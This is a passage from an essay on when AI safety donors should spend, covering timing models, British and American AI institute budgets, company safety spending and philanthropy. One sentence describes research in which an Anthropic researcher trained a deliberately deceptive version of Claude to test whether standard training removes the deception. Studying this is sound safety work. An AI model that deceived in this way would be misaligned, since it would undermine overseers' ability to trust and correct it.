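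The reversal requires the donor to know roughly where the threshold is. If the donor knows as little about it as the logarithmic curve assumes, averaging over all the possible S-curves gives something close to that curve again. Someone who thinks safety needs a critical mass of effort therefore has to say roughly how much effort that is before they can use the argument.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) includes an S-curve in its model of one funder who controls all the effective altruism community's money for AI safety. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research slowly goes out of date, and competition makes influence more expensive. The best spending rate ranged from 5% to 35% of capital a year. Both extremes assumed that safety was hard, with a median date for human-level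 AI of 2050 for the lowest rate and 2030 for the highest. The community was then spending at most 3% a year, so under the model it should have spent faster even if timelines were long.

Those results date from October 2022. The model has about 40 inputs, some of which Cook set after five minutes' thought. He estimated the community's wealth at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which collapsed the following month. Donors who save their money in case transformative AI comes late risk similar losses.

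The model's results also show little of the rising part of the S-curve. When the funder's starting capital rose from $400 million to $2 billion, each extra $100 million added about 0.8 percentage points to the model's discounted probability of success. Each extra $100 million added 0.5 points between $2 billion and $4 billion, and only 0.1 between $4 billion and $40 billion. One likely reason is that Cook and Corlouer assumed steeply diminishing returns within each year, so doubling a year's research spending speeds up research by only about 23%.

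They said the model's biggest weakness, especially for people with long timelines, is that it does not properly represent research the funder doesn't pay for, such as work in universities. They reasoned that this omission is unimportant if there is little outside research, but that if there is a lot, it doesn't matter when the funder spends. The crowding argument is that the second case will happen, so the model cannot count as evidence against that argument.

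### Patient donors among impatient ones

*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) models two funders who support the same cause but differ in patience. Each has a fixed budget and decides when to spend it. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient funder pays for everything at first while the patient one invests, and then the patient funder pays for everything from then on. Even a slight difference in patience produces this split. It can also happen when the money reduces the risk of human extinction, even though the benefits of avoiding extinction are permanent.

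The impatient funder has an advantage in this arrangement. Knowing that the patient funder will cover the later years, the impatient one spends faster than they otherwise would, and the patient one has to take over sooner. With logarithmic returns to each year's spending, the takeover comes after

t = ln(1 + q × e^(d₂/d₁ − 1)) / d₁

years, where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the impatient and patient funders' annual discount rates and *q* is the ratio of their budgets multiplied by the ratio of those rates. With equal budgets and rates of 5% and 1%, the patient funder waits about 24 years.

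Beliefs about AI could have a similar effect. A donor who thinks transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year has reason to discount later spending by about 20% a year. Under the formula, a second donor with the same budget who puts the chance at 5% would wait about five years. Donors who expect AI late would then save while those who expect it soon fund current work.

Waiting can be very valuable to a small patient funder. As the patient funder's share of the money shrinks towards zero, a rule that forces them to spend a minimum each year becomes almost as bad for them as losing their whole budget. American charitable foundations, for example, have to pay out at least 5% of their assets a year.

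Trammell, however, assumes that funders have fixed budgets and that no new funders join them. If the crowding argument is right, governments and companies will bring much larger budgets later. The years that others leave unfunded are then the ones before those budgets arrive, so the advice reverses and the donor should spend now. Waiting suits a donor who expects AI to come late and larger spenders to stay away.

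### How much money the field can use

The 1/*x* rule assumes that funders can turn money into useful work. In 2022, Cook and Corlouer thought funders had too little capacity to vet projects and too few projects that could grow and still give high returns.

The shortage of people to vet projects has persisted. In 2026, Coefficient Giving expected each new AI grantmaker it hired to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. With one fewer hire, the money that person would have directed would usually go unspent for another year. The foundation published those figures to attract applicants, so it had a reason to stress the shortage.

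Established organisations can nevertheless grow quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a recommendation of more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. It also describes $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is roughly tripling its capacity. This grant is more than double what the foundation gave Epoch over the previous four years. The two grants total almost $60 million a year, so the field can use a good deal of new money even if transformative AI comes soon. That annual total is still far below the tens of billions that Forethought had in mind.

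If a foundation already has more money than its staff can vet projects for, another dollar given to it adds no work before an early deadline, so the 1/*x* rule overstates what that dollar achieves if timelines are short. A donor who can find and check projects personally does not have this problem, because they supply the scarce judgement as well as the money.

If transformative AI comes late, early money can increase what later money achieves. Suppose larger spenders offer $50 billion before 2040 but can use only $10 billion of it well because there are too few trained people. If a $10 million training programme that starts in 2026 lets them use another $100 million well, each dollar of the programme does as much as ten ordinary dollars in that world. By the 1/*x* rule, this is as much as a dollar does in a world that spends only $1 billion. The advantage disappears if the larger spenders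 would have trained the same people in time themselves.

### Projects that take five years or more

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, explained why the value of early work depends on its kind. The further away a danger is, the more likely it is that specific research done today will address the wrong problem, or that others would have done it anyway. He thought such research could be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while work that helps the field grow or improves its direction could be worth ten times as much if done early.

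Ord also thought that an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work. At 25% annual growth, that would take about 21 years, and ten years would produce only nine hours. A hundredfold increase is therefore possible only if transformative AI comes very late or recruitment is unusually fast, and Ord expected growth to slow once the people easiest to interest had joined.

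Late money also cannot easily replace research in which each stage depends on the results of the one before. A government that hires a thousand researchers in 2038 may not be able to fit ten such stages into two years. Ord was less sure of this than of his other points, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of only a couple of years. He added that a field may need some early research to gain the academic standing that attracts mainstream researchers.

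Ord's March 2026 essay, *Broad Timelines*, applies this reasoning to projects that need five or more years, such as founding a research field or an organisation, or training promising students. One of his examples is Giving What We Can, which he helped to launch in 2009 and whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined. He also cites AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to establish as a field about ten years ago and which now has hundreds of practitioners. Because both examples are successes, they show that early work can grow a great deal, but not how often it does. They also don't show whether larger funders would have started the same projects a few years later.

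Ord expects governments, and probably the leading AI companies and technologies, to be different by 2035, so he is less enthusiastic about projects designed around present conditions. Forethought's examples of work that suits longer timelines include building a community of safety researchers in China and supporting candidates for junior political office, who might hold more powerful positions later. A funder who started either in 2034 would achieve little by 2035.

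Greenblatt expects projects aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI comes late, and thinks projects aimed at long timelines would hold up less well if AI comes early. Forethought partly agrees, because urgent research also builds a community that can later work on other problems. For example, a grant that pays ten people to study today's AI systems leaves the field with ten experienced researchers in 2035, whereas outreach to secondary-school students will have produced almost no researchers by 2028.

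## How much governments and science funders have spent on AI safety since 2023

Governments had no institutes for testing advanced AI before 2023. The United Kingdom and the United States each set one up that year, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed in 2024. According to the crowding argument, the budgets of institutes like these will grow until a donor's money adds little. So far the United Kingdom has spent a lot but planned almost no growth until October 2026, while the American institute's budget has been small and nearly constant.

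Money a minister has announced is less certain than money a legislature has approved, so the table gives the status of each sum. British financial years start in April, and American ones start in October of the previous calendar year.

| Institute | Period | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | from April 2023 | £100m | announcement, with no yearly split |
| UK | 2025/26 | £66m | allocation |
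| UK | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m a year | plan |
| UK | no period given | £120m extra | announcement, October 2026 |
| US | 2024, 2025 and 2026 | $10m a year | money from Congress |
| US | 2025 and 2026 together | $10m | loan from another federal fund |
| US | 2027 | $28m | president's request |
| Canada | five years from 2024 | C$50m | announcement |

All these figures are budgets rather than audited spending. They also understate what governments spend worldwide, because they leave out other countries' institutes. The European Union's AI Office differs because its staff enforce legal duties on the companies that build the largest models. Donors could never have paid for that work, so it doesn't directly crowd them out.

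### The British institute

The British institute started in April 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, and in February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI).

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose research spending plans list £66 million for AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations" (DSIT 2025). After that 9% cut the budget stays flat, so if prices rise by 2% a year, it will buy about 16% less in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. Over the same period, the plans more than double the annual budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, from £184 million to £400 million. Ministers therefore had money to expand research and chose to spend it elsewhere. DSIT cautions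 that the figures are a guide and that actual spending may differ.

That plan changed after a year. In October 2026, after a series of security incidents involving AI models, HM Treasury promised AISI an additional £120 million but did not say over what period (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If all of it is new money and AISI spends it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise by two thirds, from £60 million to £100 million a year.

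The money pays for AISI, which DSIT says has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models. AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running these tests. This crowds out donations that nonprofits would otherwise have sought for similar software, but it also lets them run more tests with the donations they do receive.

When ministers changed "safety" to "security" in AISI's name, they also dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work and told it to concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Early safety donors mostly cared about catastrophic risk, so they lost little from this change, and AISI has continued to fund alignment research.

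### The American institute

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. For most of the past two years it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the 2026 total at about $15 million by including half of a two-year loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund.

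Journalists give different estimates of how far CAISI's funding falls behind that of its British counterpart, AISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one eighth of AISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. Both can be right, depending on the budget figures. At $1.33 to the pound, AISI's £60 million is eight times CAISI's $10 million, and the earlier £66 million is 5.9 times the $15 million that includes the loan.

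The president's 2027 budget request would raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, an increase of 155%, according to *NIST Budget Update* by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026). It would cut NIST's total by 28%, excluding projects that members of Congress add for their districts. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists artificial intelligence as the only programme that would grow, with 34 new positions, while quantum science and biotechnology would each lose about a third of their funding.

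Congress has not yet passed a bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law, but a House committee approved one in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year, which Congress would still have to provide through a separate spending law.

The bill's sponsor, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, said at a House hearing in July that CAISI actually needed closer to $100 million a year, FedScoop reported. He had earlier offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. In November the government was running on a temporary funding measure that expires on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Such measures usually hold spending near the previous year's level,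 so the increase remains a request.

CAISI's instructions have changed more than its budget. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration took "safety" out of the name, a change that officials presented as a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Its new tasks included guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, as ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported. By March 2026, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five focus areas:

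- adoption of AI across the American economy
- international conditions that favour American AI
- competition with China
- secure deployment of American AI
- protection of American AI from adversaries

Only the last two come close to what early safety donors funded. The 2027 request includes tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats, so CAISI is still working on catastrophic risk. But if half of the $28 million went to such work, only $14 million would count towards the total in Cotton-Barratt's model. By November 2026 the institute had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

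CAISI has also lost leaders and some of its independence. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST now fills in. Transformer reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear political influence over the findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the institute more money.

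CAISI still tests models, and its staff are widely respected. But it doesn't currently publish its assessments, so they can't inform researchers, legislators or the public. A donation that pays an independent group to publish its tests is therefore as valuable as it would be if CAISI didn't exist.

### Grants to outside researchers

A government AI institute spends most of its budget on its own staff, so even a large one may replace few of a donor's grants. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks. In IFP's cost model, contracts and grants equal 10% of spending on staff and overheads, or about $7 million a year. By comparison, Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research alone is worth about $35 million a year.

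The British government competes more directly with private donors. AISI's Challenge Fund has £5 million for outside researchers, in grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That maximum is about $266,000, close to the $257,000 median of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants. A researcher studying AI misuse could plausibly apply to either funder.

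The Alignment Project resembles the early donors' work even more closely. AISI launched it in July 2025 with about £15 million for outside research on alignment and on keeping AI systems under human control. Its backers included Canada's institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI added about £5.6 million in early 2026, when the fund reached about £27 million. Only part of that total is public money, so adding the whole fund to company spending would count OpenAI's share twice.

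ARIA put £59 million (about $78 million) into Safeguarded AI, a multi-year programme to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. That is more than the total AI safety grants of three of the four main early funders. Because the programme concentrates on one technical approach, it crowds out donors to that approach much more than donors to policy work or training.

Donors and governments have also shared costs from the start. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university science outside medicine, opened a $20 million programme on safe learning systems with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The partnership let the donors use the agency's reviewers and its standing in universities. Pooling money this way doesn't prove crowding in, because the agency might have spent its share on AI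 safety anyway.

Early donations may have helped public bodies more by supporting people those bodies later hired. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, previously founded the Alignment Research Center, a donor-funded nonprofit where METR began as a team. CAISI could therefore hire someone who had already spent years on the problem. Advocates of early field-building describe this mechanism, but one career isn't enough to tell how often it works.

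A shortage of experts in testing now limits CAISI, the American institute. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that they can easily earn more in the private sector. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for at most 28, even if none of it went to computing. A bill called the EPIC Act would create a foundation through which philanthropists and companies could support NIST, for example by paying for fellowships. If it passed, a donor could help CAISI use its public money better.

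Donors can also try to increase public funding. Raising CAISI's budget from $28 million to $84 million for eight years would add $448 million. A $1 million campaign would, in expectation, add more than it cost if it raised the chance of that increase by about a quarter of a percentage point. This assumes the extra money would fund relevant work, and CAISI's list of focus areas gives some reason to doubt that.

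### How much of the money concerns catastrophic risk

Headline figures for "AI security" overstate the crowding that a safety donor faces. The British package of October 2026 included £415 million under that heading:

| Item | Amount | Overlap with early safety donors' work |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | high |
| AI biosecurity initiative | £165m | some, for donors who also fund biosecurity |
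| Centre for finding weaknesses in critical systems | £70m | low |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | low |

AISI gets 29% of the total. The biosecurity initiative may reduce the danger from engineered diseases, but it won't help align AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give its new laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the laboratory's £100 million in public funding. But the credits can't be used to pay salaries, and probably cost the companies less than their face value.

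Both governments spend far more on developing and using AI than on AI safety. UK Research and Innovation, the main British science funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That is nearly seven times the £240 million ministers had planned for AISI over the same years. If the extra £120 million for AISI falls within those years, the ratio is just over four. Some of the £1.6 billion may go to safety research, so the ratio could be lower. The British government has also backed a Sovereign AI Unit, which supports domestic AI companies, with up to £500 million.

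The gap is much wider in the United States. The government pledged $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research at a time when it expected its overall science funding to fall (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, July 2026). The administration has also asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure as part of its defence plans, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Spread over ten years, that would be $4.6 billion a year, more than 160 times the $28 million request for CAISI. Congress has not approved the $46 billion, but the request shows how much a government will consider spending on AI once it sees a military or economic reason. Safety budgets are small because governments give safety a low priority, and that can change faster than the amount a country can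 afford to spend.

### From three years to ten or twenty

Public funding is already large by the standards of the early donors, but it does not yet far exceed what donors give. If AISI receives £360 million (about $480 million) over the four years to March 2030, that will be more than the four main early funders had granted by the end of 2022. The two institutes' current budgets come to about $90 million a year, and Coefficient Giving's grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI alone add up to almost two thirds of that.

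Three years of data are too few to project American spending, because they barely narrow the range between two unlikely paths. With no growth, CAISI would receive about $100 million over the next ten years. If its budget grew by 155% every year, the increase the president requested for 2027, it would reach about $49 billion a year by 2035.

A donor can instead ask how large the American budget would have to be to change the choice between short and long timelines. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if its institute received the same share of the government budget as Britain's does. The table takes the earlier hypothetical case, in which total spending is a flat $1 billion a year, and adds a larger American budget from the third year. The short-timeline scenario lasts only two years, so it receives none of the added money.

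| Added American budget from year three | Resource ratio, ten-year world | Resource ratio, twenty-year world |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| $28m a year | 5.1 | 10.3 |
| $84m a year | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| $850m a year | 8.4 | 17.7 |

The sums under discussion in Congress would barely change the ratio. It would change much only if the US government spent on roughly the British scale, relative to its size. Even then, the ten-year ratio would rise by a factor of 1.7, which is less than the extra years alone contribute.

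Public money strengthens the case for short-timeline work only if it is both large and slow to arrive. If the United States began spending $850 million a year immediately, the short-timeline world would benefit too. The value of a donor's dollar would fall by the same proportion in both worlds, and the ratios would stay at 5 and 10. Britain committed £100 million within months of taking up the issue and revised its later plan within a year, so at least one government can move fast enough to matter in a short-timeline world. Congress, by contrast, gave CAISI the same amount three years in a row.

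Both institutes survived a change of governing party, which is some evidence that public safety bodies can last but weaker evidence about what they will do. One change of president gave the American institute a new name and new priorities, though its budget stayed the same, and the United States will hold five more presidential elections in the next twenty years.

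## What AI companies spend on safety, and whether it replaces donors' work

AI companies could easily outspend every government institute on safety. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That is about $11.9 billion a year, some 130 times the combined budgets of the British and American institutes. Outsiders don't know how much of this money pays for safety research.

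### What the accounts reveal

Anthropic published its finances in October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to list its shares on the stock market. Tom's Hardware sorts the company's main costs into three groups: serving paying customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Most safety research would fall under research and development, along with training new models. Anthropic treats its computers as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides them between training, research and customers.

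The table shows what safety would receive at different shares of Anthropic's research computing. The shares are hypothetical.

| Share of research computing used for safety | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | $119m |
| 2% | $237m |
| 5% | $593m |
| 20% | $2.4bn |

Even at 1%, Anthropic would spend more on safety computing alone, excluding researchers' pay, than the two institutes' combined budgets of about $90 million. At 5%, it would spend more in a year than the four main early funders had granted by the end of 2022. The true share could be well below 1%, and a company's safety figure may include work that early donors never cared about, such as stopping a chatbot from being rude to customers.

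Staff numbers give some indication of safety spending. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing. On 31 August, after several security incidents, the company announced that it was moving about 150 product engineers, about 3% of its staff, to security, reliability and privacy work. If each engineer costs at least the $350,000 a year that IFP estimated for a technical employee at CAISI, the group costs more than $50 million a year, five times CAISI's regular funding.

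Little of Anthropic's spending on security, reliability and privacy replaces donations. Better security makes a dangerous model harder to steal, which matters to people worried about catastrophe, but no donor would have paid for Anthropic's internal security. Reliability and privacy mostly benefit customers. Anthropic can also move the engineers back to their previous work whenever it likes.

Safety budgets also leave out what a company gives up by being careful. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Such a delay can cost far more than a research team.

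### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to use that computing power over four years, the same period in which its new Superalignment team, led by cofounder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, aimed to solve the problem.

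By May 2024 both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team, which had about 25 remaining members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received close to 20%. Its allocation came through the company's quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for more. The team published a paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but the lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2%. That figure is second-hand, but it fits what Kahn's sources told him.

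OpenAI's pledge covered 20% of only the computing it had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount stayed fixed while the company grew. Such a pledge can quickly become a much smaller share of a company's computing. Anthropic's accounts, for example, show that its computing bill rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion a year later, so 20% of the first bill equals only about 5% of the second.

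One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could count computing used elsewhere in the company toward its pledge. On a generous reading, it had until July 2027 to meet that pledge, but it had already disbanded the team it set up to do the work.

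OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes takes that defence seriously but grants that critics have good reason to doubt it. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman said the company would emphasise testing models under development over theories about controlling future ones. OpenAI thus kept paying for safety work tied to its next products and cut back the long-range research that donors had funded first. By August 2024, nearly half of its staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

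Kahn's sources disagreed about the cause of the shortage. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence, which would mean the programme depended on Sutskever's standing with Altman. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start, which suggests that OpenAI never gave the work priority. Either account gives donors reason not to count a company's pledge as money already spent.

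### What companies have reason to fund

Companies have good commercial reasons to make their current models safe. Businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO*. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that these customers want models they can easily control and understand. He was promoting his own product, but few businesses would pay for an AI agent that might delete their files. Preventing misuse also protects a company from lawsuits and regulators. Anthropic's IPO filing has more than 90 pages of risk factors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

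Customers and legal exposure both grow with sales, so this kind of safety spending should grow with revenue whether transformative AI comes early or late. Spending tied to revenue can grow quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier.

Company money therefore lowers the value of a donor's dollar in both worlds. Suppose companies' relevant safety spending starts at $1 billion a year and grows 25% a year, while everyone else together spends a flat $1 billion a year. Company money then raises the two-year total from $2 billion to $4.25 billion, and the ten-year total from $10 billion to about $43 billion. By the 1/*x* rule, a donor's dollar loses about half its value in the two-year world and about three quarters in the ten-year world. The resource ratio between the ten-year and two-year worlds roughly doubles, from 5 to about 10.

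Commercial success can also make safety research more expensive for a company, and its researchers can run short of computing even as revenue grows. Anthropic reports that customers want more computing than it can supply. In the first half of 2026, it earned almost $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving them. An experiment that uses a dollar's worth of computing could therefore cost several dollars in lost sales, unless the computers would otherwise have trained new models.

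Companies have much less reason to fund work that could slow them down or embarrass them. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to have its AI systems improve their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. It is willing to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Research with no product use is also a poor investment for a single company, because competitors benefit from its published results without having paid for them.

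Anthropic is a partial exception. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects as well as its shareholders' interests. Its founders control 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so outside shareholders cannot easily force it to cut safety work. Amodei recently listed decisions that had cost the company money, including strict filtering of biology questions, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the cost was substantial. These decisions reduce the risk, but they don't replace a grant because a donor could not have bought any of them.

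### Model access and computing

A common reply is that companies do better safety research because they have the models and the computers. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that in 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was working on a deliberately deceptive version of the company's model Claude to find out whether standard training would remove the deception. An outsider could have tried this on a weaker public model, but would have needed Anthropic's help to try it on Claude.

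Donors cannot match the companies' computing either. One year of Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research would buy about 0.3% of the research computing that Anthropic uses in a year. But researchers inside a company may not get the computing they need, as OpenAI's Superalignment team shows.

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic is a more recent test. METR needed Anthropic's permission to do the work, which supports the reply that access matters, but the investigators didn't have to be Anthropic employees. Anthropic already had its own figure, that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks, but many forecasters greatly shortened their timelines in response to METR's report, as Mowshowitz describes in *AI #194*.

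METR's independence probably made its findings more persuasive, although its estimate of the speed-up was also more directly relevant to the forecasters' question than Anthropic's figure was. Anthropic could still redact the evidence. METR mainly needed access and skilled people for this measurement work, but an outside group would also need the company's computers for an experiment that requires training a very large model.

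### Four kinds of work

In the example above, growing company budgets reduce the value of a donor's dollar by three quarters in the ten-year world only if the companies fund the same work as the donor. That overlap varies widely. Companies don't publish these budgets, so the estimates below are based on what companies have reason to fund and what they have done so far.

Company spending probably replaces most of what donors would spend on aligning current models. Models that follow instructions are easier to sell, and companies have the best access to their own models. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists alignment as one of four priorities, alongside security, safeguards against misuse, and policy. Donors can still add something by funding tests of whether a company's methods work, or by funding methods for systems that don't exist yet.

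**Interpretability** research studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Company money may replace about half of a donor's dollar, but this is the least certain of the four estimates. A company can use the results to find faults in its products, and it can study its largest models directly. Outsiders can do similar research on models that anyone can download. Grants for checking the companies' findings, or for theory that may take ten years to become useful, face less competition.

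Company money replaces very little donor funding for outside auditing, because an auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to go easy on it. METR recently questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports, though it agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI now has what Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, calls "somewhat embedded evaluators". Donations to independent evaluators become more valuable when a company grants this kind of access, because the evaluators can examine more, but they lose much of their value if the company withdraws it. A law that made companies pay into a common fund for audits could eventually replace donors.

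AI companies' spending on advocacy can work for or against a donor's aims. Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law on the safety of advanced AI, and it supports limits on chip exports. It also shared with Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. A donor who wants strong state laws gains from lobbying for laws like SB 53, but may have to spend money opposing bills like the one Anthropic drafted. Company lobbying for such bills makes the donor's money more useful, as long as the donor still has a realistic chance of winning.

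A donor who expects transformative AI to come late therefore has more reason to fund auditing and advocacy than the alignment of current models. With more years to grow, AI companies will spend much more on aligning their products, but that growth won't give them a reason to fund their critics.

### Grants to outside researchers

Companies also give some money to outside researchers, which competes with donors more directly. In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million. Some of the money came from philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn, one of the main early safety donors. The fund first supported research on testing models for dangerous abilities, which overlaps closely with what donors support. But its initial funding was less than a third of what Redwood Research receives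 from Coefficient Giving in a year, and about what Anthropic spent on research computing every seven hours in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI's contribution to the British Alignment Project is similar in size. Researchers compete for the project's grants, which AISI runs, so OpenAI has less control over the results than it would over its own staff's work.

Anthropic has committed $200 million to working with governments to study how AI changes the economy and society, according to Hindustan Times. That is about 20 times the AI Safety Fund's initial sum, but research on jobs and growth does little to prevent an AI takeover. Gifts from the companies' founders, employees and linked foundations could become much larger than any of these programs.

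## New philanthropy from AI wealth, and whether it comes with slow or fast progress

Private giving to AI safety has grown faster than public spending. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, over ten times the combined annual budgets of the British and American institutes. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, more than its total AI safety grants up to 2022.

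### Grants for AI safety

Many of these commitments cover two or three years, so yearly payments are smaller. If the average grant lasts two years and the foundation pays it in equal parts, its payments in 2026 come to about $675 million, which is half of this year's commitments plus half of last year's.

Other specialist funders are growing too. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million and Schmidt Sciences about $10 million. With a few smaller funders, the total outside Coefficient Giving was roughly $150 million. Including Coefficient Giving, private funding for AI safety was about $500 million in 2025 and may reach $1.5 billion in 2026. These totals are rough and may count some money twice, because some funders pass on each other's money.

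A research group can now draw on several of these funders at once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists all of them except Longview among the backers who committed over $30 million to the nonprofit FAR.AI in 2025. But most of the field's money still comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes, and about four-fifths of that came from their foundation, Good Ventures.

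Mainstream foundations that have begun funding AI work mostly fund issues other than safety. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years. Its five priorities are democracy, education, culture, jobs and security. If security gets an equal share, it would receive $20 million a year, and only part of that would go to catastrophic risk.

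Coefficient Giving cites two reasons for spending faster. The head of its AI work thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, and the foundation expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready for their money. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has thus nearly tripled its commitments partly because AI may come soon, whereas proponents of the crowding argument expect funders to arrive because AI comes late. Its money will add to total funding whether timelines are short or long.

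Private money can also draw people away from public bodies. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was previously chief scientist at the British AI Security Institute. Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, has said that the British and American institutes struggle to keep staff, according to The Next Web. If a grant moves a researcher from a government institute to a nonprofit, total safety work rises by less than the grant pays for.

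### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's donors have promised

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. The company raised $81.3 billion from the listing and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That money funds the business, but the listing matters to charities because founders and staff will be able to sell their own shares on a public market.

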